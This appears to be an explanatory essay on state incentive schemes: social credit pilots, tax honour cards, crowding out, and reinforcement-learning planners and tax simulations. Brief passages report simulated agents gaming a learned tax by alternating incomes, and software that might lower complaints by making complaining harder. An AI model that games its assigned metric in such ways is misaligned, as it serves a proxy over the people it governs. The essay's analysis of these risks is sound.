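People in Kostka's survey were also more likely to approve if they assumed that private companies calculated their scores fairly and transparently. The companies had not disclosed their algorithms, so respondents had little basis for the assumption. Some of her interviewees doubted that the same standards would apply to the powerful.

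Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao tested whether support for the social credit system depends on what people have been told about it. SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System* summarises their 2019 experiment with 750 students at three universities. One group read about the system punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident, another about it punishing someone who had criticised the government, a third about both, and a control group about neither. Average support was 7.5 out of 10. Reading about the drunk driver did not raise support, but learning about the political use lowered it by 12 per cent, and the fall was larger among students who got their information only from state media.

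At least ten local governments had written penalties for petitioners or protesters into their schemes. Few people would have learned of this from state media. Xu, Kostka and Cao read 646 reports from the three most important state outlets and found that 2.8 per cent had a negative tone. Only one mentioned possible political repression, in a single sentence.

They conclude that people support social credit partly because they don't know how the state can use it. But a 12 per cent fall from 7.5 still leaves support at about 6.6. Some of the students had just read about the government punishing a critic and may have answered less candidly than usual, in which case the true fall was larger.

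### Whether the scores changed behaviour

There is little evidence that city scores changed residents' behaviour. Fu and Hou describe both awareness of the government pilots and participation in them as low, which would limit any effect on behaviour. Another of Kostka's studies found that only half of 62 pilot projects had developed far enough by 2022 to track individuals as well as companies. She told The Wire China that some local governments seemed to be putting on a display for their superiors without investing much in it.

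The Longshan records, which come closest to measuring behaviour, show that a small group took part often while most residents did so only occasionally. But it is unclear how many of the frequent volunteers would have volunteered without the points. Retired women with free time and friends on the residents' committee may already have been doing much of this work. To find out whether the points changed behaviour, researchers would have to compare Longshan with a similar city that had no score, or follow the same residents from before the scheme began. The Longshan study instead sorts participants into groups, and Liu and Rona-Tas mainly analyse Meritown's rules.

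The score probably made Meritown's public servants volunteer, because their promotion depended on their score. But a large employer could achieve the same by requiring volunteering in its staff rules.

Some evidence suggests that scores affect how people treat one another. In a national online survey of 2,028 people, which Xu, Kostka and Cao also analysed, 62 per cent said they would look differently at a friend with a low score or hesitate to think well of them. This fits Genevsky's finding that students trusted low scorers less even though he had assigned the scores at random. However, the survey shows only what people said they would do. The Munich experiment remains stronger evidence than anything from these cities that a score can make people behave better.

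### From penalties to perks

Rongcheng's scheme alarmed Chinese legal scholars and policymakers because much of the conduct it punished was legal. From 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a series of documents that limited what social credit records could contain. They required every penalty to have a basis in national legislation and reserved blacklists for serious violations. Rongcheng then made its scheme voluntary and stopped penalising low scores. By May 2022, according to MERICS, all the pilots that had used points to steer behaviour beyond what the law required had closed or become voluntary.

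Public opposition also stopped at least one scheme. During the pandemic the city of Hangzhou proposed to rate residents' health from 0 to 100, taking off 3 points for smoking five cigarettes and adding 1 for sleeping seven and a half hours. The city backed down within four days.

The central government has also shown some caution about automation. A revision of the Administrative Penalties Law in January 2021 called for humans to evaluate evidence that the authorities collect digitally. MERICS took this as a sign that the government did not see automation as the way forward for social credit.

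The European Union prohibited social scoring in its AI Act, while China has kept social credit and tried to standardise it. On 31 March 2025 the Communist Party and the State Council issued national guidelines with 23 measures, which the State Council presented as a way to build a unified national market. Interesse, in *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*, explains that the guidelines forbid blacklisting or other penalties without an explicit legal basis and require punishments to be proportionate. They also promise people and firms with good records easier access to public services and finance. Most of the detail concerns businesses, with new blacklists for sectors such as property and recruitment. Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) observed that China still had no comprehensive social score, but that the guidelines did not better protect citizens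 from state control.

Requiring a legal basis restrains a city more than it restrains the national government, which can write new penalties into law. Clement Yongxi Chen, a legal scholar at the Australian National University, told The Wire China that many laws and regulations now include the vague idea of trustworthiness. The requirement also does not help people whom a repressive law already targets, because social credit enforces that law too.

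A national social credit law would settle some of these questions, but as of January 2026, NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed it as not enacted. Regulators have meanwhile filled some of the gaps with national rules on removing negative records ("credit repair"), which took effect on 1 April 2026. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* explains these rules for companies.

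Fujian province brought in its own social credit regulation on 16 September 2026. According to *《福建省社会信用条例》将于9月16日起施行* (2026), a report carried by the state news agency Xinhua, the regulation calls for stronger rewards, more standardised penalties, and procedures for objections and credit repair. Penalties remain in heavy use. Between the start of 2025 and August 2026, Fujian's courts made about 94,000 additions to the defaulters' blacklist and imposed spending restrictions about 425,000 times. They also processed about 71,000 credit repairs for individuals. Businesses can earn relief from inspections. The province grades 2.28 million of them from A to D by risk, and inspectors generally leave alone the 598,000 graded A.

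For individuals, Fujian's best-known reward is in the city of Xiamen, where residents can use a personal rating called the Egret score to get credit at public hospitals, so they no longer have to pay a deposit or queue several times to settle the bill. By the end of July 2026, 67 medical institutions offered the service and 999,000 residents had activated it. Xinhua reports that it had saved them more than 14 million minutes, or about 14 minutes each. The perk is popular, but that isn't evidence that anyone behaves better to get it. Residents without it can still pay and queue as before, but they would be worse off if hospitals cut back the ordinary payment desks because most patients no longer used them.

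## Public honour as a reward, and what rewards do to people's own reasons

A prestige reward is public recognition or rank that people receive for complying and value for the standing it gives them. People would still want a material perk, such as a heating discount, if nobody else could find out about it, but a secret medal is worth little. Xiamen's Egret score, for example, lets residents skip a hospital deposit, a material perk that saves them time but earns them little admiration. Public shaming also relies on people's concern for their standing, but it exposes bad conduct and threatens to take standing away.

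Public honours appeal to governments because they cost little. *Increasing Tax Compliance through Social Recognition* (Chetty, Mobarak and Singhal, 2014) compares recognising taxpayers to how museums raise money by naming buildings after donors. The state pays for a card or a ceremony, and most of the value comes from what other people think of the recipient.

That value depends on how few people hold the honour. Suppose a city's residents are spread evenly on a scale of civic merit from 0 to 100, and the city gives a certificate to those who rank highest. Neighbours can't see merit directly, so they judge each other by who has the certificate.

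| Share of residents with a certificate | Average merit of holders | Average merit of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 99.5 | 49.5 |
| 50 per cent | 75 | 25 |
| 90 per cent | 55 | 5 |

The average resident scores 50, so when few people have the certificate, they score far above the average. As more people qualify, those without it fall further below the average. The gap between the two groups is 50 points in every row, so the incentive to qualify doesn't shrink as the city widens the honour. But once most people have the certificate, that incentive comes from fear of disgrace, and the scheme works by shaming those who lack it.

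### Pakistan's honour cards

In July 2012 Pakistan announced an honour card for the 100 biggest taxpayers in each of four categories: corporations, partnerships, the self-employed and wage-earners. At about the same time it began publishing the income tax paid by every taxpayer. Slemrod, Rehman and Waseem (2022), in *How Do Taxpayers Respond to Public Disclosure and Social Recognition Programs?*, estimated the effect of both.

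To estimate the effect of the cards, Slemrod and colleagues used the cut-off at rank 100. A taxpayer ranked 110th has a reason to pay a little more next year, and one ranked 90th has a reason not to fall below the cut-off, but one ranked 400th has little hope of a card. The researchers therefore took the top 1,000 taxpayers in each category and compared the yearly growth in tax near the cut-off with growth elsewhere, before and after the programme began. The programme made growth about 17 log points faster among those ranked 71 to 130. Those ranked 151 to 350, who were too far away to qualify easily, showed no such change.

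A log point is a difference of 0.01 in the natural logarithm. A small increase in log points is close to the percentage increase, but a larger one understates it. An increase of 17 log points multiplies a payment by *e* to the power 0.17, or about 1.185, so a taxpayer who would otherwise have paid 100 million rupees paid about 118.5 million.

Slemrod and colleagues measured the effect of disclosure in Pakistan by comparing taxpayers with rare and common names. The tax directory identifies people to the public only by name, and the name Muhammad Aslam appears in it 15,598 times over four years. A man with that name is practically anonymous, while someone with a rare name is easy to identify. After disclosure began, self-employed people with rare names reported about 9.4 per cent (9 log points) more tax than those with common names. The effect was smaller for more common names and disappeared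 for those that appeared around 300 times.

The 17 log points for honour and the 9 for exposure cannot be compared directly, because the first figure measures a year's growth among a few very large taxpayers and the second measures the level of tax among the self-employed in general. Exposure threatened reputations, but it also let neighbours see a rich man's tiny tax bill and report him. Its largest effect was on politicians, whom the directory also identified by constituency. In an earlier version of the study, *Pecuniary and Non-Pecuniary Motivations for Tax Compliance* (2019), the share of members of parliament who filed a return rose from about 30 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

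### Honour or airport lounges

The card brought an invitation to an awards ceremony hosted by the prime minister and to two state dinners. It also brought a free passport, fast-track immigration, access to airport lounges and a larger baggage allowance. Everyone who got the honour also got the perks, so the comparison at rank 100 can't separate the effect of the honour from that of the perks.

Corporations produced almost all of the effect, and Slemrod and colleagues found no significant change among the other three categories of taxpayer. The estimates for those three are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable response, especially from wage-earners, because only a few dozen taxpayers were near each cut-off. But there is no good evidence that individuals paid more of their own money for either the honour or the lounge.

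Slemrod and colleagues favour the explanation that corporations are different because they can advertise their status to customers. They point out that foreign-owned firms and drug companies, whose customers care less about a firm's good name, did not seem to respond. They also suggest that chief executives may have wanted the card's personal benefits for themselves while shareholders paid the extra tax. The lack of an apparent response from drug companies counts against this, since their executives could have used the lounges too.

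The estimate for corporations is 41 log points, but those near the cut-off had grown unusually slowly in the two years before the programme. Adjusting for this lowers the estimate to 27 log points, which suggests that part of the jump was a recovery from that slow growth.

The cards also reward the amount of tax a person pays rather than honesty. A rich person can qualify while evading some tax, and a shopkeeper who declares every rupee will never owe enough to qualify.

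### Recognition in Bangladesh and Bavaria

Recognition without the perks did much worse in Dhaka. The Bangladeshi tax authority delivered letters to 16,252 firms, which it had grouped into clusters of typically about ten neighbours. In some letters, the authority offered a gold, silver or bronze recognition card. In others, it warned that it would tell the firm's neighbours whether the firm had paid its value-added tax.

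In clusters where at least 15 per cent of firms had paid the year before, 30 per cent of the comparison group paid during the trial, as did 29 per cent of firms offered a card. The warning about neighbours raised payment from 30 to 34 per cent, and from 5 to 11 per cent among firms that had paid nothing the previous year. In clusters with fewer payers, no letter had a detectable effect. Chetty and colleagues conclude that firms respond most when they stand out badly from the firms around them.

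The cards may have failed because of how the authority awarded them. According to *Social Incentives and Tax Compliance in Bangladesh*, a summary by the randomised-trial research network J-PAL, a firm received its card only if its cluster also reached a minimum filing rate. A firm that met its own requirements could therefore get nothing because of its neighbours. If the cluster succeeded, several firms on the same floor of a market might hold the same card. The results are preliminary, and some of the rise under the warning may come from firms making sure that the authority recorded payments they were already making.

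A German experiment found that rewards can do some harm. Protestants in Bavaria owe a small local church tax, which the church can legally enforce but never has, so anyone who pays it does so for reasons of their own. In *Extrinsic and intrinsic motivations for tax compliance*, Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of adding threats or rewards by varying the letters that the church sent to 35,603 people in 2012. Some letters told people that if they paid, they would have a small chance of receiving public thanks in a local newspaper, a cash prize of up to €1,000, or both.

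J-PAL's *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany*, which summarises a 2015 draft, reports that the offers led people who had paid more than they owed the year before to give still more, but made those who had underpaid 1.3 per cent more likely to underpay again and 16 per cent less likely to increase their payment. It made little difference whether the prize was money or recognition.

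The people who reacted badly to the offers of rewards had shown little sense of duty to begin with, so their reaction is weak evidence that rewards destroy it. The researchers had designed the offers to make the tax seem voluntary, and evaders apparently saw it that way. The published paper concludes that threats and rewards did not displace people's own motives. Still, a government that offers a prize for obeying a law risks making the law look optional.

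Recognition can have an effect even when it is private. Bittschi, Dwenger and Rincke (2021), in *Water the Flowers You Want to Grow?*, found that fewer German church members left after the church thanked them privately for past payments, though the effect was temporary. Nobody else saw the thanks, so they could not have raised anyone's standing.

### What software would change

No AI ran any of these schemes. Pakistan ranked people once a year from their tax returns, and the church and Dhaka's tax authority sent letters. An automated governing system could rank people continuously, use many more grades and cover everyday conduct.

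Automation would probably affect behaviour most by adding more grades of honour. Pakistan's card changed the behaviour of taxpayers near rank 100 but not those near rank 200. If software divided the same list into fifty grades, almost everybody would be close to a boundary and have something to gain or lose. With continuous ranking, people would also know where they stood. Slemrod and colleagues assume that taxpayers could not respond to the card until they could work out their rank from the first directory.

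These changes would also make each honour less prestigious. Few people would boast about moving from grade 31 to grade 30, or about a rank that changes every day. Prestige may also depend partly on who confers the honour. An executive can talk for years about having dined with the prime minister, but a notification from a scoring program may not bring the same prestige. So software can recognise many more people, but we can't estimate the total effect by multiplying the Pakistani estimate by the number of citizens it would reach.

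### How a fine made parents later

Crowding out is the weakening of people's own reasons for acting well when someone adds a payment or penalty.

Suppose a resident rates the time and trouble of an evening's volunteering at 8 and her own reasons for doing it at 10, so she volunteers. The city then offers a reward worth 3 to her, and because the work now feels like a badly paid job, her own reasons fall to 4. The reward and her reasons now total 7, which is less than 8, so she stops. A reward of 5 would have brought the total to 9 and kept her volunteering. But if the city later withdrew that reward and her own reasons stayed at 4, she would stop volunteering, even though she used to do it without a reward.

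In a famous study, *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four, and a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, for parents more than ten minutes late. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

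Averaging Gneezy and Rustichini's figures gives the following numbers of late arrivals per centre each week:

| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. The usual interpretation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. On this view, they still saw it as a service after the fine ended, and it was now free.

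Gneezy and Rustichini give more weight to another explanation, in which parents' consciences did not change. The contract did not specify a penalty for lateness, so parents may have feared that the centre would eventually expel their child. They learned from the small fine that nothing worse was coming. This would explain why lateness rose gradually over the first few weeks, as parents tested how much the centre would tolerate, and why it did not fall after the fine was removed, since parents still knew that they would not face anything worse.

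A government using an automated system should worry about adding penalties at all if they damage conscience, but if they only show people how mild the authority is, it can avoid the problem by keeping a heavier penalty in reserve.

### Doubts about the day-care result

*Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reports Nick Brown's doubt that the daycare study took place exactly as described. Brown found it odd that the number of children in each centre appeared never to change. But the study's paper gives only one figure per centre, which may be enrolment. Brown also says that the economist Ariel Rubinstein had asked to speak to the centres' staff, and that Gneezy and Rustichini had lost the list of names. Gelman had not examined the study in detail.

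Gneezy and Rustichini then ran a follow-up, in which the managers agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. In their short draft, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), lateness again rose under the fine and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was greatest among families who had often been late before. This counts slightly against the explanation based on conscience, because one would expect a fine to do most damage to the most scrupulous parents.

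By contrast, *Is a fine still a price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) found very little sign of crowding out in an online survey about the same situation. Respondents said that a fine would make them more punctual and that they would go back to their old habits once it ended. But people imagining a fine may not behave like parents who are actually running late, so the survey is weaker evidence than a field experiment would be.

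The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining parents for late pick-ups at its 32 children's centres in January 2013, and these fell from an average of 159 a month to 96. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, credit the way the town designed and justified the scheme. Parents helped to design it, and the town justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

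Lateness in Asnières was already rare, at about 0.6 per cent of pick-ups, so most parents evidently felt they ought to be on time. The fine did not destroy that feeling, and the consultation may have strengthened it. The threat of exclusion also meant that parents could not assume the fine was the worst penalty. We cannot tell which of these features worked, because the town introduced them all together and had no comparison group.

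Deschamps and Pénin also note that small payments are the most likely to backfire, because they weaken people's own motives without offering much in return. A scheme that awards a trivial number of points for every good deed would be especially at risk. They cite research suggesting that a reward can instead strengthen a motive when people take it as appreciation, and the Bavarians who gave more after the offer of a prize may be an example. But public honour loses some of its meaning for all volunteers once everyone knows that volunteering earns rank, because onlookers can't tell who is generous and who wants the rank.

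### When the score becomes the goal

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes another way rewards can affect people's reasons. A person whose values are rich and hard to put into words enters an institution that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts using that version to decide what to do. Someone who buys a step counter to get healthier ends up caring about steps, and a student who went to university out of curiosity ends up caring about grades.

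Nguyen thinks numbers attract people in this way because they are clear and make it easy to compare ourselves with others. Institutions design them to mean the same thing everywhere, which requires leaving out whatever is particular to one person's life. In his view, people who adopt such a measure as their goal partly let institutions decide what matters to them.

Unlike a captured person, someone gaming a score knows that the points are not the purpose. Crowding out weakens people's own reasons, whereas capture gives them new ones. If a city stopped attaching benefits to its score, people whose own reasons had been crowded out would stop volunteering, while captured residents would go on collecting points.

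If capture were common, it would change the argument that automated systems can get people to comply with rules they have not endorsed. Captured residents would endorse the rules, or at least the score, and the city would no longer need to pay them. Their approval would be poor evidence that the rules were good, because the scheme had produced it.

Nguyen's examples and analysis establish that value capture can happen, but not how often it does. Many people use numbers without their values changing. A runner can time every lap and still rest an injured knee because she remembers why she trains. A Meritown official who volunteers only to win promotion is responding to an incentive without adopting new values. A measure can also improve someone's aims, as when a household reads its meter and first notices how much electricity it wastes.

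Capture also requires people to pay attention to the score, and most of the people in Kostka's survey who lived under a government pilot didn't know about it. The danger is greater where a score is constantly visible, as it would be in a continuously updated public ranking, and where people have few other signs of how well they are doing.

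## Systems that learn which incentives work

Officials wrote the rules for Meritown's points and Pakistan's honour cards. When a reward failed to change behaviour, someone had to notice and think of a better one. An authority could instead choose a number to raise, such as total tax paid, and let software search for the rewards that raise it.

Systems that learn which incentives work mainly use reinforcement learning. A program tries different actions, records how each one affects the number it is meant to raise, and gradually shifts towards those that increase it. The result is a policy, which in this field means a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A learned policy might reward the same conduct generously in March and not at all in April, because the budget has shrunk or people have stopped responding, whereas a fixed scoring rule gives the same points until officials change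 it.

Learning by trial and error on citizens would be slow, and the errors would harm them. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, avoided most of these problems by training the software on simulated people.

### DeepMind's common-pool experiment

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, had groups of four strangers play an online game with a shared pool of 200 units. In each round, a planner divides the pool among the players, who decide how much to keep as earnings and how much to return. The game multiplies whatever they return by 1.4 and puts it back in the pool, which can't hold more than 200. The game ends if the pool runs out. A group can keep the pool at 200 by returning about 71 per cent of it each round, but each player earns more in the short run by keeping everything and letting the others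 refill it.

The simplest planners follow a fixed formula. If the pool holds *R* units, a player's share is

*w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × (the player's last return ÷ everyone's last returns).

When *w* is 1, everyone gets an equal share. When *w* is 0, shares are proportional to what each player returned in the previous round. Values in between mix the two.

Suppose all four players receive 50 units in the first round. Ana returns 40, Ben 30, Cara 10 and Dan nothing. The 80 units they return become 112, which the planner divides in the second round:

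| | Kept in round 1 | Equal share (*w* = 1) | Mixed (*w* = 0.5) | Proportional (*w* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 28 | 42 | 56 |
| Ben | 20 | 28 | 35 | 42 |
| Cara | 40 | 28 | 21 | 14 |
| Dan | 50 | 28 | 14 | 0 |

Equal shares give Ana no reason to keep returning more than Dan. Proportional shares give her a strong reason, but they also shut Dan out permanently, because a player who receives nothing has nothing to return.

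To find something better, Koster and colleagues first recorded 537 games under various planners. They trained neural networks on these records to predict how much a person would return, given the offers, the size of the pool and what everyone had returned before. They then used these virtual players in place of people to train a new planner, by reinforcement learning, to maximise the total that the four players kept over 40 rounds. After training ended, they tested the planner on new people, with 40 groups playing under it and 40 under each of the three formulas in the table.

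Players under the learned planner earned about 150 per cent more in total than those under proportional shares, the most productive of the three formulas. Their earnings were also more equal, with a Gini index of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 under proportional shares (0 means that everyone has the same and 1 that one person has everything). Equal and mixed shares had even lower Gini scores, but mainly because nobody earned much.

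With proportional shares, 60 per cent of games lasted to the final round, but at least one of the four players was no longer receiving anything by then. With the learned planner, 65 per cent lasted that long, and all four players were still receiving something in more than half of those games.

The learned planner divided a full pool fairly evenly, but when the pool ran low it favoured the players who returned most. If a player returned nothing, it typically gave that player nothing for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. Dan would have lost some income but had another chance to contribute.

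### A rule that people could understand

Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitates this behaviour. It uses the same formula but sets *w* to (*R*/200)²², which stays close to zero until the pool is almost full. With 150 units in the pool, Dan would get less than a tenth of a unit. With 190 he would get about 15, and with 200 he would get the same 50 as everyone else.

In a second experiment, with 40 groups under each planner, players earned about as much under the simple rule as under the learned planner, and their earnings were more equal under the simple rule. The researchers then trained another planner on all the data they had collected. Players earned somewhat more under this planner than under the simple rule, but their earnings were again less equal.

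Players nonetheless preferred the simple rule. They rated it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were keener to play under it again. The instructions may explain part of this preference, because players under the simple rule read how it worked, whereas those under the learned planner read only that it aimed to make them all as much money as possible. Players may therefore have liked having an explanation as much as they liked the rule, which would fit the Munich finding that people judged a transparent score more legitimate than an opaque one.

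A government could also use software to find a policy and then publish a plain version of it. In the study, the plain version reduced earnings little or not at all. It is an open question whether that would hold for a tax or benefits system, where far more matters than the size of one pool.

When 40 groups played three games in a row under the learned planner, their earnings rose from the first game to the third, while earnings under proportional shares fell. This suggests that players did not learn to game the planner as they got to know it. But the three games lasted only about 80 rounds in total and involved small sums. A brief exclusion cost players pennies, but could leave a benefit claimant unable to pay the rent. The players also could not talk to each other, vote or leave for a different planner, all of which citizens may be able to do.

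### The model and the goal

A government could use the virtual players to test thousands of incentive schemes before trying any on real people. In the common-pool game, the virtual players predicted the results well, even for the simple rule, which was not in their training data.

A planner's incentives can backfire if it is trained on a wrong model of the population. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier DeepMind study, used a game in which one player received 10 coins a round and the other three received between 2 and 10. Players could put coins into a fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a planner shared it out. The researchers trained one planner on imitations of people and another on simulated players who maximised their own earnings. When incomes were unequal, the second planner gave most of the fund to the three poorer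 players. The richest player then stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. People who tried both planners preferred the first by 57 per cent to 43.

These planners were meant to win votes. After playing under two planners, people voted for the one they wanted to play under again. The planner trained on human play won 66 per cent of the vote against equal shares and 61 per cent against returning to each player 1.6 times what they had put in. It won only 54.5 per cent against sharing the fund according to the fraction of income each player contributed, and had no reliable lead over that rule when incomes were most unequal. It also won 62 per cent against human referees, whom the researchers had trained for about an hour and paid £2 a vote.

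The vote-winning planner gave almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their income. The common-pool planner, whose goal was earnings, used temporary exclusion. The games were too different for a clean comparison of the two goals, but in both, the software could only search for ways to raise its assigned score. A government could use the same method to raise revenue or reduce the number of complaints. If making it harder to complain led to fewer complaints, the software's score would improve.

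Koster and colleagues say their results don't support "AI government". They present Democratic AI as a way to develop policies, and want elected representatives to keep control of implementing them.

### Taxes designed in simulation

Tax design depends on the same two things, as a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001 makes clear. It gives the best tax rate on an extra pound earned at a given income as

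(1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *αe*).

*G* is the value the government places on an extra pound for people above that income, where 1 is the value for an average person. *α* is based on how the number of people earning about that much compares with the number earning more. *e* measures how strongly incomes respond to changes in the share people keep. If *G* is 0.25, *α* is 1.5 and *e* is 0.25, the best rate is 67 per cent. If people respond more strongly, with *e* at 1, it falls to 33 per cent. If *e* stays at 0.25 but the government cares more about high earners, with *G* at 0.7, the best rate is 44 per cent.

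*The AI Economist* (2020) replaced the Saez formula with reinforcement learning. In a simulated world, software workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses, while a planner set tax rates for seven income brackets and shared out the revenue equally. The planner was trained to maximise equality multiplied by productivity, and it scored 16 per cent higher on that measure than the Saez formula. Compared with having no taxes, it raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent.

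The comparison with the Saez formula favours the planner, because the formula does not directly maximise equality multiplied by productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that in a one-step economy, where the formula is known to be optimal, the learned taxes only matched it.

The simulated workers also learned to game the tax by alternating between high and low incomes. Suppose the rate is 60 per cent on the first 100 coins and 30 per cent above that. Someone who earns 100 in each of two years pays 120 in total, while someone who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays 90.

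Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, point out that the planner set tax rates above 50 per cent at every income and up to 80 per cent on lower incomes, which few governments would consider. Low earners still gained overall after receiving their share of the revenue, but voters might judge the policy by its rates alone.

Newer work uses language models. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language model set the taxes, and its simulated society did better than under three other tax systems, including Saez's. *LLM Economist* (2025) uses language models as the taxpayers, and treats the best rate as one that keeps changing, because the taxpayers' responses change whenever the rates do. These results are about software, which may not respond as people do. A language model playing a plumber can object to a tax rise but keep working the same hours, when a real plumber might work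 less. The 2026 survey adds that the ranking of tax schedules depends on the chosen measure of welfare, and on people not responding in ways the simulation leaves out, such as moving abroad.

Tacchetti and colleagues describe the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage. They also warn that learned policies may not withstand people who set out to exploit them. Citizens who know that their behaviour will train the next policy could act differently now to get better terms later.

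### Personalised steering

Software can also influence people by changing what they see, without paying or fining them. A nudge changes how choices appear in a way that predictably alters behaviour, without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. In *‘Hypernudge’*, Yeung (2017) uses the title word for nudges that software personalises and keeps updating. She contrasts a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump is the same for every driver, including an ambulance driver. Google Maps suggests a route to each driver and, if the driver ignores it, suggests another from the new position.

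Hypernudges adapt to the person's own reactions and to trends across the whole population. The data also go back to the designer, who can reuse them elsewhere. Yeung, who was writing mainly about companies, calls hypernudges extremely powerful, but the effect was small in the best recent test.

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a 60-day trial with 13,463 American users of Fitbit, Google's activity tracker. One group got no extra messages. Three others got one message each morning or afternoon encouraging them to walk more, such as help with planning or a reminder of the benefits. For the first of these three groups, the software picked the message and time at random. For the second, it followed a fixed rule based on a survey about what kept each person from exercising. For the third, it learned which message to send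 and when from how many steps people took after each one.

| Extra daily steps with learned messages, compared with | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 |
| Fixed rule | 238 | 135 |

Participants had been walking about 5,600 steps a day, so the gain over no messages in the second month was a little under 4 per cent. That month's differences from random messages and from the fixed rule were not statistically significant. The fixed rule, which behavioural scientists had designed, did no better than random messages. Lee and colleagues could analyse only 7,711 participants, 86 per cent of whom were women. All had volunteered, and presumably most wanted to walk more, so the trial can't show whether such messages would move people towards a goal they did not share.

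Learning whom to nudge may matter as much as learning what to say. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) studied reminders to renew financial aid among more than 53,000 students at the City University of New York. In a 2017 trial, the reminders raised the share who filed early from 37 to 43 per cent. Athey and colleagues used the trial data to estimate the effect of reminding only half the students. Reminding the best-chosen half would have achieved about 75 per cent of the gain from reminding everyone, compared with 50 per cent for a random half. Choosing the students least likely to file, as many organisations would, did very poorly, because the reminders worked better on students who were already fairly likely to file. An authority that only predicts who will break a rule may therefore target the people it is least able to influence, and it needs a randomised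 trial to find out whether it is doing so.

New York's school authority has already combined simulation with personalised advice. In *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) worked with the authority to send pupils lists of good nearby high school programmes that were very likely to admit them. They first ran simulations on the previous year's applications, from 72,197 pupils. If the authority recommended every suitable programme to every suitable pupil, too many would apply to the same programmes, which would then reject pupils who had been told they were almost certain to get in. The researchers therefore limited how many pupils received each recommendation.

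In the trial, 16.4 per cent of the 444 pupils who received a list applied to a programme on it. Of the 822 who received no list, 10.5 per cent applied to a programme that the software would have recommended to them. In the first group, 5.6 per cent got a place at such a programme, compared with 3.3 per cent in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. No programme rejected a pupil to whom the authority had recommended it.

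Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which matches are desirable is a value judgement. They counted a school as good if it had high graduation and college-readiness rates and an adequate safety rating. The lists also left out programmes for which the authority could not estimate a pupil's chances, such as those that hold auditions, so pupils would have had to find those without the authority's help.

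## What it means to call a machine decision neutral

The software that recommended high schools to New York pupils did not benefit from where they enrolled. But Chiang and colleagues first had to decide what makes a school good, and parents could disagree with their definition. Whether the software's advice was neutral depends on which of three things "neutral" means.

Consistency means similar cases get similar answers. Impartiality means whoever decides has nothing to gain from the result. Value-neutrality means the decision doesn't rest on a choice that people reasonably dispute, such as whether to help the poorest first. A landlord who turns away every tenant with children is consistent but not value-neutral. A judge with no stake in the outcome is impartial but may still sentence two similar burglars differently.

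Tyler and Mentovich don't include value-neutrality in their definition of neutrality, so we can't learn from their research whether people obey more readily when they think a rule contains no contested choices.

### Ranking four households

Suppose a welfare office can afford two emergency grants and has four applicants who are behind on rent. Its software records how much money each applicant has left per week and predicts their chance of eviction with and without a grant.

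| Applicant | Money left per week | Chance of eviction without a grant | Chance with a grant | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 20 | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| Finn | 40 | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| Gita | 60 | 50% | 30% | 20 |
| Hugo | 80 | 40% | 5% | 35 |

If the office sets the software to help the poorest, Eva and Finn get the grants. If it sets the software to prevent as many evictions as possible, Finn and Hugo get them, because Eva will probably lose her home either way. On average the grants prevent 0.5 evictions under the first goal and 0.75 under the second. People would disagree about whether that difference justifies leaving Eva without a grant. Better predictions wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides can accept every figure in the table.

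Under either goal, the software ranks the same records the same way every time and gains nothing from the result. It is consistent and impartial, but it isn't value-neutral, because the office chose the goal.

The office also chose the data. Suppose the income figures come from last year's tax returns, and Gita has since lost her job and has only 10 a week. With current bank records, the grants for the poorest would go to Gita and Eva, and Finn would miss out. The office may have good reasons to prefer tax returns, which are harder to fake, but using them leaves Gita without a grant.

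The office also has to decide how many grants to fund. On the original figures, Gita comes third under both goals, so whether she gets help depends entirely on that cut-off. Setting it means deciding how much of a limited budget should go to tenants in trouble.

Consistency and impartiality can fail too. If Eva looks after a disabled brother and the form has no box for it, the software will treat her like anyone else with 20 a week. A self-adjusting system is consistent only until its rule changes. A program has no financial interest in its decisions, but its owners can have one, for example if a contractor earns a fee for every refused claim.

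### Why officials turn to numbers

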